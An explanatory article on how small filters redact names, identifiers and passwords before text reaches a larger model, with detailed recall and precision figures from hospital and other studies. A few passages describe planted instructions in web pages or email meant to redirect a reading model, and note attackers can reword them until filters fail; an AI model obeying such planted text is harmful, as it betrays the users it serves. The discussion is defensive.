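# How reliably a weak filter can sanitise what reaches a stronger model

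## What a filter in front of a stronger model does, and how its failures are counted

A large AI model often receives text after a smaller program, called a filter, has removed or changed parts of it. The reader is the more capable model that receives this text, or a person working with such a model.

Filters work on spans, continuous stretches of text that each count as one item to remove. The filter replaces each span with either a placeholder, a visible marker such as [NAME], or a surrogate, a realistic false value that leaves no sign of the change. Some systems keep a list of the swaps on the user's machine and restore the true values in the stronger model's answer. Some also add a checker, a model that inspects the filtered text and decides whether it can be sent. *A Survey on Collaborating Small and Large Language Models* (2025) describes small models in this position as gatekeepers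 for sensitive information, and companies already sell such products as "AI gateways", according to *SurrogateShield* (2026).

Hospitals are among the users of such filters. *Morpheus* (Rorris, Stanitsa and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that replaces names, addresses and record numbers in Greek hospital notes before a language model extracts research data from them. The program runs on an ordinary laptop and takes about three seconds a note.

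A software firm has much the same problem with passwords. Coding assistants send files to models that outside companies run, and those files may contain passwords or API keys, which are strings that let one program log in to another. *LLM-Redactor* (Agyemang, Kponyo and colleagues, 2026) points out that the outside company may log the text, keep it, train on it or have to produce it in a legal case.

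A filter can also protect the model from the text it reads. Suppose a service lets a model read web pages, job applications or email for a customer. An outsider can plant instructions in such a document, hoping the model will obey them, and the service may want a filter to remove them before the model sees them.

The filter is usually the weaker of the two models because every text has to pass through it, so it must be cheap and fast to run. When the filter is used for privacy, it also has to run where the text is already held, because a hospital that sent its notes to an outside model for cleaning would be disclosing them. OpenAI (2026) built its Privacy Filter for this role. It has 1.5 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that make up a model) but uses only 50 million at a time, so it can run on a laptop or in a web browser. Large models are sometimes used instead. In *Institution-Specific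 LLM Prompting Recovers PHI*, Palacios, Neeley and colleagues (2026) used commercial ones as filters at Texas Children's Hospital, under a contract that barred the provider from keeping the notes or training on them. A strong model could also screen for planted instructions, but it would then be reading the instructions it was meant to be shielded from.

### Removal and recovery

A filter can fail by missing items on its list. It can also remove every item and still fail, if the reader can work out what the items stood for or reach the same end without them. People often confuse these two failures. Agyemang and colleagues write that the privacy guarantee of redaction is exactly the detector's recall, so if the detector finds 95% of email addresses, 5% leak. Recall is a sound measure of the first failure, but it doesn't measure the second. Such detectors cannot catch the phrase "the CFO whose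 wife works at the competitor", which is the paper's own example, because it contains no name or number to find.

In privacy research, de-identification means removing or changing details so that a text no longer identifies a person. Re-identification means working out who a de-identified text is about, or what a removed detail was. An attacker is a reader that attempts re-identification. In most studies, the attacker is a model that researchers have given this task as a test. Background knowledge is whatever the attacker knows or can look up beyond the filtered text.

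A direct identifier, such as a full name or passport number, singles out a person by itself. A quasi-identifier, such as an age, town or job, is harmless alone but can single someone out when combined with others. The distinction is a little loose in practice. Rorris and colleagues count date of birth as a direct identifier, though many people share the same one, and count admission dates, doctors' names and the hospital's name as quasi-identifiers.

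### Recall, precision and the gold standard

Researchers score a filter by comparing its output with a gold standard, a set of texts in which people have marked, or at least audited, everything that should be removed. Recall is the share of those items that the filter removes, and the miss rate is one minus recall. Precision is the share of removed items that needed removing. F1 combines precision and recall in a single number.

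The Texas study gives a worked case. Its annotators marked 5,322 items in 97 notes. Claude Sonnet 4.6, with instructions that listed only the standard legal categories, missed 211 of them and made 679 replacements that matched nothing in the gold standard. It therefore removed 5,111 items correctly, and:

- recall = 5,111 / (5,111 + 211) = 96.0%
- precision = 5,111 / (5,111 + 679) = 88.3%
- F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 0.920

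F1 weights both kinds of error equally, which is odd for a privacy filter, where a missed name usually does more harm than a needlessly deleted word. Palacios and colleagues therefore treat recall as the main safety measure.

Recall alone doesn't show whether a filter is useful, since a program that deletes the whole document scores 100%, as Rorris and colleagues remark. *A local language model layered with rule-based and neural detectors* (2026) reports a less extreme case. Its most cautious setting missed only 10 of 889 items in a set of nursing notes, a recall of 98.9%, but its precision was 54.3%, so nearly half of what it removed could have stayed. Removing too much reduces utility, meaning how much of the text's use for the intended task survives filtering. The Greek study measured this loss directly by checking 6,747 clinical details that had to come through intact. The filter damaged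 2.8% of them, mostly drug names and conditions named after people. Because this filter inserts surrogates, nothing marks the damage, and a reader may find a plausible surname where the name of a disease used to be.

Scores from different papers can rarely be compared directly, because they depend heavily on the unit being counted. OpenAI reports that its filter has an F1 of 0.842 on passwords and keys in program code when scored by token (a word or fragment of a word), and 0.617 when the whole span has to match exactly.

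The gold standard can also be wrong. In Texas the models removed 414 items that the annotators had not marked, and these counted as errors. An expert reviewed 49 of them and judged all to be genuine identifiers, mainly hospital abbreviations and building names. Palacios and colleagues then had the ten most disputed notes marked again, and the recall of the same model with the same instructions fell on those notes from 0.972 to 0.847. The size of the drop is not typical, because the notes were chosen for their disagreements, but a filter's score of 98 or 99% may also be too high. Human annotators miss identifiers too. In a 2008 experiment that *Towards Automatic Generation of Shareable Synthetic Clinical Notes Using Neural Language Models* (2019) describes, 14 clinicians searched 130 notes for identifying details, and their recall ranged from 0.63 to 0.94.

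### What American law asks a filter to remove

Much of this research takes its list of items from HIPAA, the US Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act of 1996. HIPAA's Privacy Rule allows a hospital to treat a record as de-identified in two ways.

Safe Harbor is a checklist. eCFR's *Other requirements relating to uses and disclosures of protected health information*, the government's online text of the rule, names 18 categories, which cover the patient and also the patient's relatives, employers and household:

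- names;
- places smaller than a state, although the first three digits of a postcode may stay if the area they cover has more than 20,000 people;
- dates other than the year, and ages over 89;
- telephone numbers, fax numbers and email addresses;
- social security, medical record, health plan, account and licence numbers;
- vehicle and device identifiers, web addresses and IP addresses;
- fingerprints and other biometrics, and full-face photographs;
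- any other unique identifying number, characteristic or code.

The hospital must also have no "actual knowledge" that what remains could identify someone.

Under expert determination, which has no set list of identifiers to remove, a person with suitable statistical training must conclude, and document, that there is only a "very small" risk that an anticipated recipient could identify a patient from the record, alone or combined with other reasonably available information.

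Safe Harbor mostly checks whether listed identifiers have been removed, while expert determination considers whether someone could recover a patient's identity. Safe Harbor's "actual knowledge" condition also addresses recovery, but only to a limited extent. The US health department (HHS)'s *Guidance on De-identification of Protected Health Information* (2012) gives the example of a patient whose record lists the occupation "former president of the State University". A hospital that knows this is in the record has not met the standard merely by deleting the listed identifiers. Yet knowing of published research on re-identification does not by itself count as actual knowledge, and HHS does not expect hospitals to assume that every recipient has the skills to re-identify patients. HHS also says that both routes leave a risk of re-identification that is very small but not zero.

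Even the checklist leaves room for dispute. Rorris and colleagues say that Safe Harbor does not require the removal of the treating hospital's name and address. Palacios and colleagues place hospital abbreviations and building names under the last, catch-all category. Whichever reading is better law, a filter's recall can move by several points depending on which one the annotators adopt. (The list above is the one in force in July 2026. An amendment to the Privacy Rule takes effect on January 19, 2027; GAO's *Department of Health and Human Services*, a review by Congress's audit office, describes its subject as care coordination and patients' access to their records.)

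### From items to documents

Recall is measured per item, but a hospital sends whole documents, and one missed name can be enough to expose a patient. If the filter catches each item with probability r, and misses are independent, it catches all n items in a document with probability rⁿ.

| Recall per item | 5 items | 20 items | 55 items |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 59% | 12% | 0.3% |
| 0.96 | 82% | 44% | 11% |
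| 0.98 | 90% | 67% | 33% |
| 0.99 | 95% | 82% | 58% |
| 0.999 | 99.5% | 98% | 95% |

Even at a recall of 0.98, a filter misses at least one item in a third of documents with 20 items each. The Texas notes averaged about 55 items, so at a recall of 0.96 the formula gives 11% of notes clean. For 99% of such notes to be clean, the filter could miss only about one item in 5,500.

These figures show the scale of the problem but are not predictions, because real misses cluster. A filter with a recall of 0.98 misses 100 items across 100 notes of 50 items each, and the number of clean notes depends on how those misses are distributed. If the misses are independent, about 36 notes are clean. If the filter fails completely on two notes in an unfamiliar format, the other 98 are clean. If every note contains one item of a kind the filter never recognises, no note is clean.

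Misses are known to cluster within documents, so *TIDE 2.0* (2026), another clinical filter, calculates its margins of error by resampling whole notes rather than single items. Misses can also cluster extremely by kind of item. *MedDeID enables locally governed clinical-text de-identification from real or synthetic training data* (2026) tested a general-purpose OpenAI detector on hospital notes, where it found 82.5% of dates, 12.6% of healthcare organisations and none of the 31 professions. In the Texas study, 29% of Sonnet's misses were institutional names and codes, and the four best models shared about a fifth of their misses.

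Of the studies here, only the Greek one allows the formula to be checked against a count. Its notes held 15.9 items on average and the filter removed 96.59% of them, so if misses were independent, 42% of notes would have at least one item left. The count was 210 out of 500, or 42.0%. The match is partly luck. Nearly three-quarters of the misses were the discharging hospital's name or address in the letterhead, and because each note has only one letterhead, these misses were spread over many notes. If the filter does not recognise a hospital's letterhead, it is likely to make the same miss in note after note, so the average is a poor guide to how well it will work for that hospital.

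What counts as an item matters at least as much. Excluding the hospital's identity from the count lowers the share of notes with something left over from 42% to 10.4%. Counting only complete values linked to a patient, such as a relative's telephone number, lowers it to 3 notes in 500.

The same arithmetic applies to passwords, since an intruder may need only one working key from a file. It also applies to planted instructions, but the difficulty there is the value of r.

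### How far the comparison with medical records goes

Removing identifying details from medical records is one of the few kinds of filtering with both a long record of counted misses and tests of what a determined reader can do with the remaining text. The computer scientist Latanya Sweeney published a program for replacing these details in 1996, and since then shared competitions have let research groups test their filters on the same annotated notes. The law lists the details to remove, so it is clear what counts as a miss. Researchers have also tried to identify patients from records with such details removed. Palacios and colleagues cite Sweeney's work on hospital discharge data from Washington State that carried no names or addresses. Using news reports, Sweeney matched 35 of 81 named patients to their records.

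The author of a medical note is not trying to defeat the filter. A nurse writes a patient's name in the usual way, and when the filter misses it, the cause is a rare surname, a local abbreviation or an odd layout. These causes recur at a fairly steady rate, so misses in one batch of notes are a fair guide to the next batch from the same hospital. Someone who plants instructions, however, can keep changing the wording until something gets through, so recall measured on ordinary text is at best an upper limit on the filter's recall on planted instructions. Agyemang and colleagues mark redaction as no defence where the input has been disguised.

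Passwords in code are much closer to the medical case, because programmers mostly leave them there by accident. But a reader may guess a deleted town from the rest of a letter, whereas the surrounding code doesn't reveal a deleted key if the key was random. The medical evidence on misses therefore applies to passwords fairly directly, but the evidence on reconstruction hardly applies. Planted instructions are also hard to filter because nobody has a list of 18 categories to search for, and an ordinary sentence like "forward this to the accounts department" can be an attack in a different email.

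## How lightweight filters find what to remove

Filters differ mainly in how much of the surrounding text they use to judge each item, and those that use more take longer to run. Yashwant, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Redacting Personal Data*, timed several designs on 100 invented résumés of about 500 characters each. Pattern matching took a median of 0.2 milliseconds per résumé, and designs that add a small language-processing model took 13 to 38 milliseconds. A typical call to the large model behind the filter took about nine seconds, so none of these designs would slow the service noticeably.

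### Patterns and checksums

A pattern, usually written as a regular expression, describes the format of an item. An American social security number, for example, is three digits, a hyphen, two digits, a hyphen and four digits. The program returns every stretch of text that matches, with its position and category. A pattern can also require certain characters nearby. The résumé filter treats five digits as a postcode only after a two-letter state code, and a date as a date of birth only after "DOB" or "Date of birth", so it keeps employment dates.

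Some numbers carry a check digit, which allows a second test. For a payment card, the program doubles every second digit from the right, subtracts 9 from any result above 9, and adds up all the digits. The total must be divisible by ten. The number 4111 1111 1111 1111 gives 30 and passes. About one in ten random 16-digit numbers also passes, so the test removes most false alarms. It can also cause misses, because a real card number with one mistyped digit always fails.

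According to *Pattern recognizers*, the manual for Pdftools' commercial redaction program, users can choose whether a failed checksum rejects a match or only lowers its confidence score. Related words near the match raise the score. Hsu and Berlin (2026), in *Broad and Efficient PII Detection with Unified Labels*, leave checksums to a later step so that their filter still reports mistyped or partly masked numbers.

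Patterns miss anything without a fixed format and cannot distinguish between things that share one. An email address is usually recognisable from its form alone, as Hsu and Berlin note, but a row of digits could be a bank account number or an order number. The same limits apply outside privacy. A pattern can find an API key if the issuer uses a fixed format, but it cannot find a password that somebody made up or a planted instruction.

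### Lists of known details

A dictionary filter compares the text with lists of first names, surnames, towns or hospitals and returns the matches. Sweeney's 1996 program combined such lists with patterns. But no list contains every name, and many names are also ordinary words.

A shorter list of details already on record often works better. A hospital already has the patient's name, address and record number in its database, so it can search each note for exactly those. Similarly, Yashwant and colleagues' program searches each résumé for its owner's full name and each part of that name. It ignores capitals, so it finds both "ANDRE KOWALCZYK" in the heading and "Andre" further down, without first having to detect that "Andre" is a name. But exact matching misses nicknames, misspellings and anyone the system has no record of. Patterns and this rule together found 800 of the 900 personal details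 in the résumés. The other 100 were the names of the applicants' references, one in every résumé.

### Named-entity recognisers

A named-entity recogniser is a model trained to mark the names of people, organisations and places in text. It gives each name's position and type. Because it uses the rest of the sentence, it can find names that aren't on any list.

Presidio, a free tool from Microsoft, combines a recogniser of this kind with patterns. According to Microsoft's documentation, each detector can use rules, a model or both, and developers can add their own detectors. Thoughtworks (2026), a software consultancy, has used Presidio to filter what reaches language models at companies with strict data-sharing rules, and warns that it isn't foolproof.

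On the résumés, adding a name recogniser raised recall from 88.9% to 100%. This was an easy test because the 100 references shared just five names and every résumé had the same layout. Even so, the recogniser labelled "jack" in "pallet jack" as a person, and the team had to add a list of words to ignore.

False positives are much more common in some kinds of text. In a maths lesson, "Riemann" may refer to a pupil or to the mathematician behind Riemann sums. In *Redact or Keep?*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) ran Presidio with its default settings on transcripts from two online tutoring companies. Only 15% of what it flagged at one company and 30% at the other was personal information. A name recogniser also misses details that are not names, such as a job or an illness, so these need a separate detector.

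### Token classifiers: the example of Privacy Filter

A token classifier labels every token in a text, and its makers can choose labels that mark private information. OpenAI built its Privacy Filter, released in April 2026, from a language model trained to predict the next token. It replaced the output layer with one that scores privacy labels, let each token draw on the text after it as well as before it, and trained the modified model on annotated examples. The filter labels the whole text in one pass, which is much faster than generating an answer token by token.

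The model has eight layers. Each contains 128 small sub-networks, or "experts", and uses only four of them for each token, which is why 50 million of the 1.5 billion parameters are active at a time. Within a layer, a token can draw on the 128 tokens on either side, so the window is 257 tokens including the token itself, or roughly 190 English words.

Privacy Filter has eight categories: private people's names, addresses, email addresses, phone numbers, private web addresses, private dates, account numbers and secrets such as passwords. A span may be several tokens long, so each category has four labels: B for the beginning of a span, I for inside, E for the end, and S for a span of a single token. Another label, O for "outside", marks tokens that don't need to be removed. This gives 8 × 4 + 1 = 33 possible labels for each token.

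OpenAI uses the sentence "Ben Morgan lives at 12 3rd St." as an example. If each word is one token, the correct labels are B-person and E-person for the name, O for "lives" and "at", and B-address, I-address and E-address for the rest. Suppose the model gives the last three words these probabilities (invented here for illustration):

| Word | O | B-address | I-address | E-address | S-address |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
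| 12 | 0.15 | **0.70** | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.10 |
| 3rd | **0.50** | 0.03 | 0.40 | 0.05 | 0.02 |
| St. | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.04 | **0.80** | 0.05 |

Taking the most probable label for each word gives B, O, E, which would leave "3rd" in the text. That sequence also isn't legal, because only I or E of the same category may follow B. Privacy Filter therefore compares whole sequences and takes the legal one with the highest score. B, I, E scores 0.70 × 0.40 × 0.80 = 0.224, and the next best legal sequence, O, O, O, scores 0.0075. The decoder changes the label on "3rd" from O to I, and the filter removes the whole address.

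Seven tokens with 33 possible labels each allow about 43 billion sequences, too many to check one by one. The Viterbi algorithm instead works from left to right and, at each token, keeps only the best legal sequence ending in each label. Its computation grows in proportion to the length of the text.

Decoding makes the labels consistent but not necessarily right. If the model had given "St." a probability of 0.89 for O and 0.01 for E, the best legal sequence would be O, O, O, at 0.067. The decoder would then label "12" as O despite its high probability of B, and the filter would miss the entire address.

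### Trading recall against precision

The decoder also has six adjustable numbers, called biases, each of which makes one kind of step between labels more or less likely: staying outside a span, entering one, continuing it, ending it, returning to ordinary text afterwards, or immediately starting another span. Software Mansion's *Interface*, the documentation for a code library that runs the model, lists zero as the default for all six. A positive value makes a step more likely, although the documentation's note on entering a span reverses the sign.

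In the sentence "Ask Jordan first", a model might give "Jordan" a probability of 0.70 for O and 0.25 for a one-word name. With the biases at zero, the name stays in the text. A bias of +1.2 on entering a span multiplies the one-word name's score by e^1.2, or about 3.3, which raises it to 0.83, so the filter removes the name. This bias increases recall, but it applies to the whole text, so it also lowers precision by removing other words with similar scores, including "Jordan" where it means the country. Graehl (2026), in *Strong Multilingual Privacy Tagging at Encoder Speed*, gets a similar effect by adding a single number to the score of the O label throughout.

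Tonic.ai, which sells a competing filter, tried 30 combinations of two of these biases in *Benchmarking OpenAI's Privacy Filter* (2026). The most aggressive combinations found 14 of the 15 personal details in four short texts, but they also increased the number of flagged items fivefold and labelled words such as "our" and "please" as people's names. Four texts are too few to give a reliable rate, but they illustrate the problem with the biases, which can only move the cut-off. If the model scores "please" about as high as a real email address, no cut-off separates them.

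The default setting removes too much from some kinds of text and too little from others. Uppala (2026), in *OpenAI Privacy Filter*, found that the setting removed too much on most privacy test sets, but that on English financial documents it missed more than it wrongly removed. Tonic.ai found that it missed a great deal in health records and web pages. Users therefore need to choose the setting by testing it on a sample of their own documents.

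### What the design leaves out

Privacy Filter has no category for occupations, diagnoses or operations, and changing the biases can't create one. A user who wants to add one has to train the model further. This may not take much data, because the model seems to learn more distinctions than it has labels for. When Tonic.ai examined the model's internal activity, first names and surnames formed separate groups, even though both get the same label.

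With GLiNER models, the user instead supplies the category names along with the text. One of these models, *GLiNER2-PII* (2026), distinguishes 42 types of item. According to Hsu and Berlin, most models of this kind have to process the category descriptions again with every text, so a more detailed policy takes more computation.

Even within the eight categories, the boundaries are hard to apply. In an example from OpenAI's announcement, the filter removes names and contact details from a business email, but it also removes a product's launch date and a project file's number, neither of which obviously identifies a private person.

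Privacy Filter also uses limited context. It accepts texts of up to 128,000 tokens, but it judges each token mainly by its surroundings. The code in vLLM, a program for running language models, applies the 257-token window in every layer, so information can travel in stages across at most 8 × 128 = 1,024 tokens in each direction. OpenAI tested messages in which the writer says that "marigold" will stand for an account number and gives the number much later, and recall fell as the gap grew. Position also matters within a sentence. The filter found 92% of phone numbers when a phrase like "my home number" came just before them, but 57% when it came just after. The filter can therefore remove a surname on one page and miss it on another, an error that a search for known details would prevent.

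The filter also has no information about what the reader already knows. *Reversibility-Verified De-identification for Cloud-Local LLM Inference* (Hu, Yu and Wang, 2026) gives the example of a message about a 67-year-old who had a stent fitted in the cardiology department of a named hospital three months ago, takes aspirin daily and wants advice on exercise. The message contains only quasi-identifiers, but someone with access to the hospital's admissions could probably work out who the patient is. A label on a single token cannot capture this risk, because it comes from combining several details with outside knowledge.

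### Prompted small language models

A small language model can also act as a filter. It receives the text with written instructions and returns a list of what to remove. It can look for anything the instructions can describe. For example, the instructions in *Beyond Direct Identifiers* (2026) tell a model to record job titles as occupations and to split "18F" into an age and a gender.

*RedactOR* (Singh, Dzialo and colleagues, 2025) describes a system of this kind at Oracle for medical records. It has to remove the 76 in "76 yrs old" but keep it in "oxygen saturation rate is 76". Language models are unreliable at counting characters, so the system has the model return each item with a few neighbouring words, which an ordinary program uses to locate the item in the text. The system then masks the items found and runs the model again, which directs the model to those it missed. With a model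 of 3 billion parameters, the second pass brought the largest gain, and for most types of item the gains had levelled off by the third.

These models need a lot of computation for a filter. Graehl found that open language models small enough to run on one 96-gigabyte graphics processor were 30 to 1,100 times slower than a token classifier, and less accurate. They also do badly on long texts. When Zhang and colleagues gave a model of 4 billion parameters whole tutoring conversations, it found 54% of the personal details in those under 2,000 characters but only 11% in those over 20,000. A model that writes a list can stop too early, which a token classifier can't do because it must label every token.

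### Cascades

A cascade runs a lightweight method first and a language model second. The language model can review what the first method found or look for what that method could not find.

Zhang and colleagues use a language model to review what simpler filters flag. Patterns and two token classifiers first flag everything that might be personal. The system removes pattern matches such as email addresses immediately, and the language model reads each remaining candidate in context and decides whether to redact it, which is easier than finding every name in a long transcript. With a 31-billion-parameter reviewer, precision at one tutoring company rose from 71% to 93%, while recall stayed at 97 to 98%. Averaged over both companies, F1 was 0.958, compared with 0.767 when a model of the same size and family searched whole conversations on its own.

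The reviewer's size still matters. On conversations chosen because pupils shared names with people in the maths problems, a 4-billion-parameter reviewer barely improved on a token classifier alone at one of the companies (F1 of 0.577 against 0.574). The larger reviewer reached 0.894. It ran on a laptop, but one with 128 gigabytes of memory. This design should also suit passwords, because patterns can flag every string that looks like a key and a model can then separate live keys from the sample keys in a manual.

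A reviewer that only checks what the first stage flagged will miss occupations or surgical history if the first stage doesn't look for them. Hu and colleagues therefore have the second stage run its own search. Patterns and a name recogniser collect phone numbers, account numbers and names. A language model on the user's own machine then reads the text for details such as age, hospital department and past operations, and rereads it for anything it missed. A further step checks which of these details could identify someone in combination.

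The language model is necessary because such details can take almost any form. A list of job titles contains "bus driver", but a patient may say "I do the school run in the number 12". Similarly, a list of operations will not contain "they put a stent in after Easter". A filter has to interpret these sentences to recognise the occupation or operation in them.

On Hu and colleagues' invented test records, the cascade found 95.1% of the details in the gold standard. It also extracted, on average, 1.43 times as many items as the gold standard contained. They argue that recall on direct identifiers can approach 100%, because these come in a limited number of forms. Quasi-identifiers have no such limit, since almost any detail may identify someone to a reader with the right background knowledge. Recall on them is therefore meaningful only if the researchers specify what the attacker knows.

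## How often filters miss things in ordinary text

Direct identifiers come in a limited number of forms, but the share that filters miss varies widely between tests. OpenAI reports recall from 98% down to 58% for the same filter, Privacy Filter, on texts in which nobody was trying to hide anything. The texts differed in how closely they resembled the filter's training examples and how plainly they indicated what each item was.

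### Privacy Filter on familiar and unfamiliar text

The 98% figure comes from PII-Masking-300k, a set of synthetic texts in six European languages. OpenAI scored the filter by token, and 94% of the tokens it removed needed removing. On program files containing both real and dummy credentials, recall was 96.5%, but about a quarter of the flagged tokens were not secrets.

The filter did worse on SPY, a set of invented medical consultations and legal questions, where it found 79.5% of the marked tokens with a precision of 41.4%. OpenAI then trained it further on part of the set. Recall rose to 87.1% with 1% of the training examples, 96.0% with 10% and 98.2% with half. Precision rose more, to 96.3% with 10%, but part of that gain came from learning SPY's labelling rules. SPY marks only details about the person asking the question, so when the untuned filter removed the name of a relative or colleague,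 that counted as an error. The gain in recall is therefore better evidence that detection improved. SPY's unusual account number formats also lowered the starting score, and any organisation with its own numbering could have similar trouble.

Uppala tested Privacy Filter independently and got lower figures, partly because of a stricter rule that counts an item as found only if the filter marks its exact start and end. Under this rule, missing a surname counts the same as missing a full stop. Recall was 84.9% on 2,000 texts from PII-Masking-300k, 84.1% on English customer-support messages, 70.4% on a synthetic set from the chipmaker NVIDIA, and 49.0% on English financial documents. In the financial documents, the filter missed details in running text, such as employers' names and descriptions of benefits, neither of which it has a category for.

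### Clues, distance and language

To find out how much the filter depends on context, OpenAI generated about 1,200 short English examples of each of three kinds. In the first, a clue comes before the item ("This is my home landline number: 442 222 47571"). In the second, the clue comes after it, and in the third the item stands alone. Recall for each type of item was:

| Item | Clue before | Clue after | No clue |
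|---|---|---|---|
| Email address | 100% | 97.4% | 96.2% |
| Account number | 100% | 91.6% | 79.7% |
| Person's name | 99.4% | 95.5% | 88.5% |
| Private web address | 94.2% | 87.2% | 83.5% |
| Phone number | 91.9% | 57.4% | 31.8% |
| Private date | 89.4% | 49.6% | 22.0% |
| Password or key | 70.8% | 41.6% | 36.1% |
| Postal address | 41.4% | 36.8% | 21.4% |
| All items | 86.3% | 70.5% | 58.4% |

Some misses in the last column are defensible, because a date on its own could be a birthday or a delivery date. Those in the middle column are harder to justify, since the sentence gives the same information as the one in the first column. This may be because the model learned to use later text only in its final stage of training.

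The password result matters beyond privacy. The filter found 96.5% of credential tokens in program code, where a variable name usually identifies them, but only 36.1% of those that stood alone. A key pasted into a chat on its own is therefore much more likely to get through than one in a configuration file.

In *In the Name of Fairness*, Xiao, Lim and colleagues (2023) tested how well nine systems found names in hospital notes based on real discharge records. Recall was lower in longer notes and in notes with more distinct names. Two of the hardest notes had long blocks of medication history, with people's names scattered among the drugs and hardly any words to mark them as names.

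A filter can also miss an item when the clue that identifies it is too far away. In the "marigold" test, the account number came long after the sentence that announced it. OpenAI suspects that the training data had too few such cases, but adding more could help only partly, because the model can use clues only within a limited distance.

Recall also depends on language. It varied little across the six languages of PII-Masking-300k, from 93.7% in Dutch to 96.9% in French. OpenAI also generated texts in 13 languages that the filter's training covered thinly or not at all, and recall ranged from 80.1% in Hausa to 93.1% in Portuguese. On short examples with the clue in front, it ranged from 71.5% in Turkish to 82.1% in Korean, compared with 95.6% in English. The 95.6% conflicts with the 86.3% in the table above, although both seem to come from the same 1,181 examples, and OpenAI doesn't explain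 the difference. Even 86.3% is higher than the recall for any of the other languages on these short examples.

Uppala reports much steeper drops on a set of encyclopedic sentences, with an F1 for people's names of 0.40 in English, 0.04 in Persian and 0.03 in Ukrainian. All three scores are low partly because the filter is meant to leave the names of public figures alone. That doesn't explain the gap between the languages, which Uppala thinks arose because the training data covered some of them poorly. The Cyrillic alphabet alone doesn't explain the Ukrainian score, since OpenAI measured a recall of 89.0% in Russian.

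Other filters have the same weakness. Hsu and Berlin trained a detector on 77 public datasets, and it found every payment card, social security and tax number they checked in English, but only 65% in each of Hindi and Telugu. A detector that relies on the surrounding words to tell what a number is for does worse when those words are in Hindi, even though the digits are no harder to read.

### Twelve systems on the same hospital notes

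The Texas Children's Hospital study allows a fairer comparison between filters, because Palacios and colleagues ran all of them on the same 100 notes from the children's cancer service, in which annotators had marked 5,322 items. They tested four conventional filters and eight large language models. These are the results for the four filters and two of the models:

| System | Recall | Precision |
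|---|---|---|
| Patterns only | 57.4% | 96.4% |
| Stanford TiDE | 75.9% | about 80% |
| Patterns and a general name recogniser | 77.3% | 34.4% |
| OpenMed, a token classifier | 80.1% | 69.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 96.0% | 88.3% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 98.3% | 69.8% |

Sonnet had the best F1. DeepSeek missed fewer than half as many items as Sonnet but made more than three times as many needless replacements. The first four systems run on local machines in seconds, so they are the ones that resemble a lightweight filter in front of a stronger model. They missed between a fifth and two-fifths of the items.

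TiDE normally also searches for each patient's known details. Palacios and colleagues turned this off because the other systems had no lists of these details, so the comparison may understate how well TiDE works in practice. They also ran it on 49 neurology notes from the same hospital, where its recall was about 97% with or without the lists, the highest of any system. It missed less than 3% of items in these notes, compared with 24% in the other department's notes. The neurology notes had about eight items each instead of more than 50 and few local abbreviations, and another group had prepared them for use with TiDE, which may have helped.

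Recall also varies widely between types of item. On the cancer notes, TiDE found every medical record number but only 47.9% of phone numbers and 15.7% of the identifiers in the law's catch-all category, such as pager codes. Dates made up 72.1% of the items and names 22.3%, so the overall score mostly measures how well a system finds dates. The two categories richest in local identifiers made up only 3.7%, so a filter could miss every one of them and still have a recall of 96.3%.

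### Names that only the hospital knows

Of the 211 items that Sonnet missed, 61 were local: 38 abbreviations of institutions, 15 names of buildings or facilities and 8 department or clinic codes. For example, most of the models treated "TCH", which stands for Texas Children's Hospital, as a medical abbreviation and left it in. A filter whose instructions list only the legal categories lacks the information to identify these three letters as a hospital. For a child with a rare cancer, the hospital and a date of treatment may be enough to identify the patient.

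Palacios and colleagues then added four categories to the instructions, with examples: staff names next to professional titles, pager numbers, institutions and their abbreviations, and buildings. Sonnet then found 48 of the 61. The 13 it still missed were mostly embedded in longer clinical phrases. Averaged over five runs, its overall recall rose from 95.8% to 97.5%, but precision fell from 88.1% to 80.7% because the model also began to remove clock times, laboratory values and drug doses. Adding a list of things to keep raised precision to 82.9% and lowered recall slightly, to 96.9%.

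The result supports the paper's view that the misses came from the instructions rather than the model's ability. But it somewhat overstates the improvement, because the team wrote the new instructions after studying the misses in these same notes. New notes would contain abbreviations that the instructions don't cover. The longer instructions also did not help every model, and MiniMax M2.5's recall fell by 14 points.

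A hospital may not need a large model to catch its local identifiers. An expert later reviewed a sample of those that the annotators had overlooked, and the 49 cases involved 22 different terms. A simple list search can find 22 known terms, and the hard part is drawing up the list. The same should hold for passwords, with a company's own key formats in place of local abbreviations. OpenAI says Privacy Filter is likely to miss new credential formats and project-specific tokens, but a company that knows its formats can write patterns for them.

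### From one hospital to another

Hospital filters long had a reputation for near-perfect scores, based largely on shared competitions. The research programme i2b2 (Informatics for Integrating Biology and the Bedside) prepared annotated hospital notes for contests in 2006 and 2014. Researchers still train and test filters on these notes, now often under the name n2c2. According to *Not What the Doctor Ordered*, a survey of the field by Aghakasiri, Zambare and colleagues (2025), trained systems typically reached a recall in the mid to high 90s, in percent, on the kind of notes they had learned from.

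That compares well with the clinicians in the 2008 experiment, the best of whom reached 94%. People are also slow. In *Towards Fair and Efficient De-identification*, Zambare, Aghakasiri and colleagues (2026) cite a 2004 study that measured 250 to 350 words a minute. They timed BERT, a small language model that researchers often turn into a token classifier, at about 2,000 words a second on a data-centre processor, roughly 400 times as fast.

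But the high scores often fell when systems were tested on notes from other institutions or specialties. Aghakasiri and colleagues cite studies from 2012, 2019 and 2024 that found this. Xiao and colleagues' test included two systems trained on the competition data. On names in notes from a different source, Beth Israel Lahey Health, the system trained on the 2014 set had a recall of 94.4% and the one trained on the 2006 set had 75.1%. The two systems also use different methods, so the training data cannot explain the whole gap.

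Zambare and colleagues trained models on referral letters from Alberta, then tested them on other letters from the same collection and on discharge summaries from MIMIC-III, a public set of American hospital records. BERT's recall was 99% on the letters and 98% on the summaries. Recall fell from 97% to 85% for a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, and from 90% to 64% for a Qwen model with 7 billion. When the models were trained on the American summaries and tested on the Canadian letters, recall fell less, by 3 points for Llama and 5 for Qwen. One likely reason is that the models had 1,000 American summaries to learn from and only about 160 Canadian letters.

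The larger models were therefore not more robust. BERT's 98% is probably close to a best case, because the team used the same software to fill both sets of notes with false names, addresses and numbers. The test changed the style of the notes but not the kind of identifiers in them. In a real move, the local abbreviations and building names would also change, and the Texas models missed these.

### Whose names filters miss

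A filter with a good average can still protect some people less than others. Xiao and colleagues took 100 templates based on real discharge records and filled them with names from 16 sets, which differed by gender, racial or ethnic group, how common the names were and the decade they were popular. This gave 16,000 notes with 116,160 mentions of names. Every set was used with the same templates, so differences in recall between the sets came from the names.

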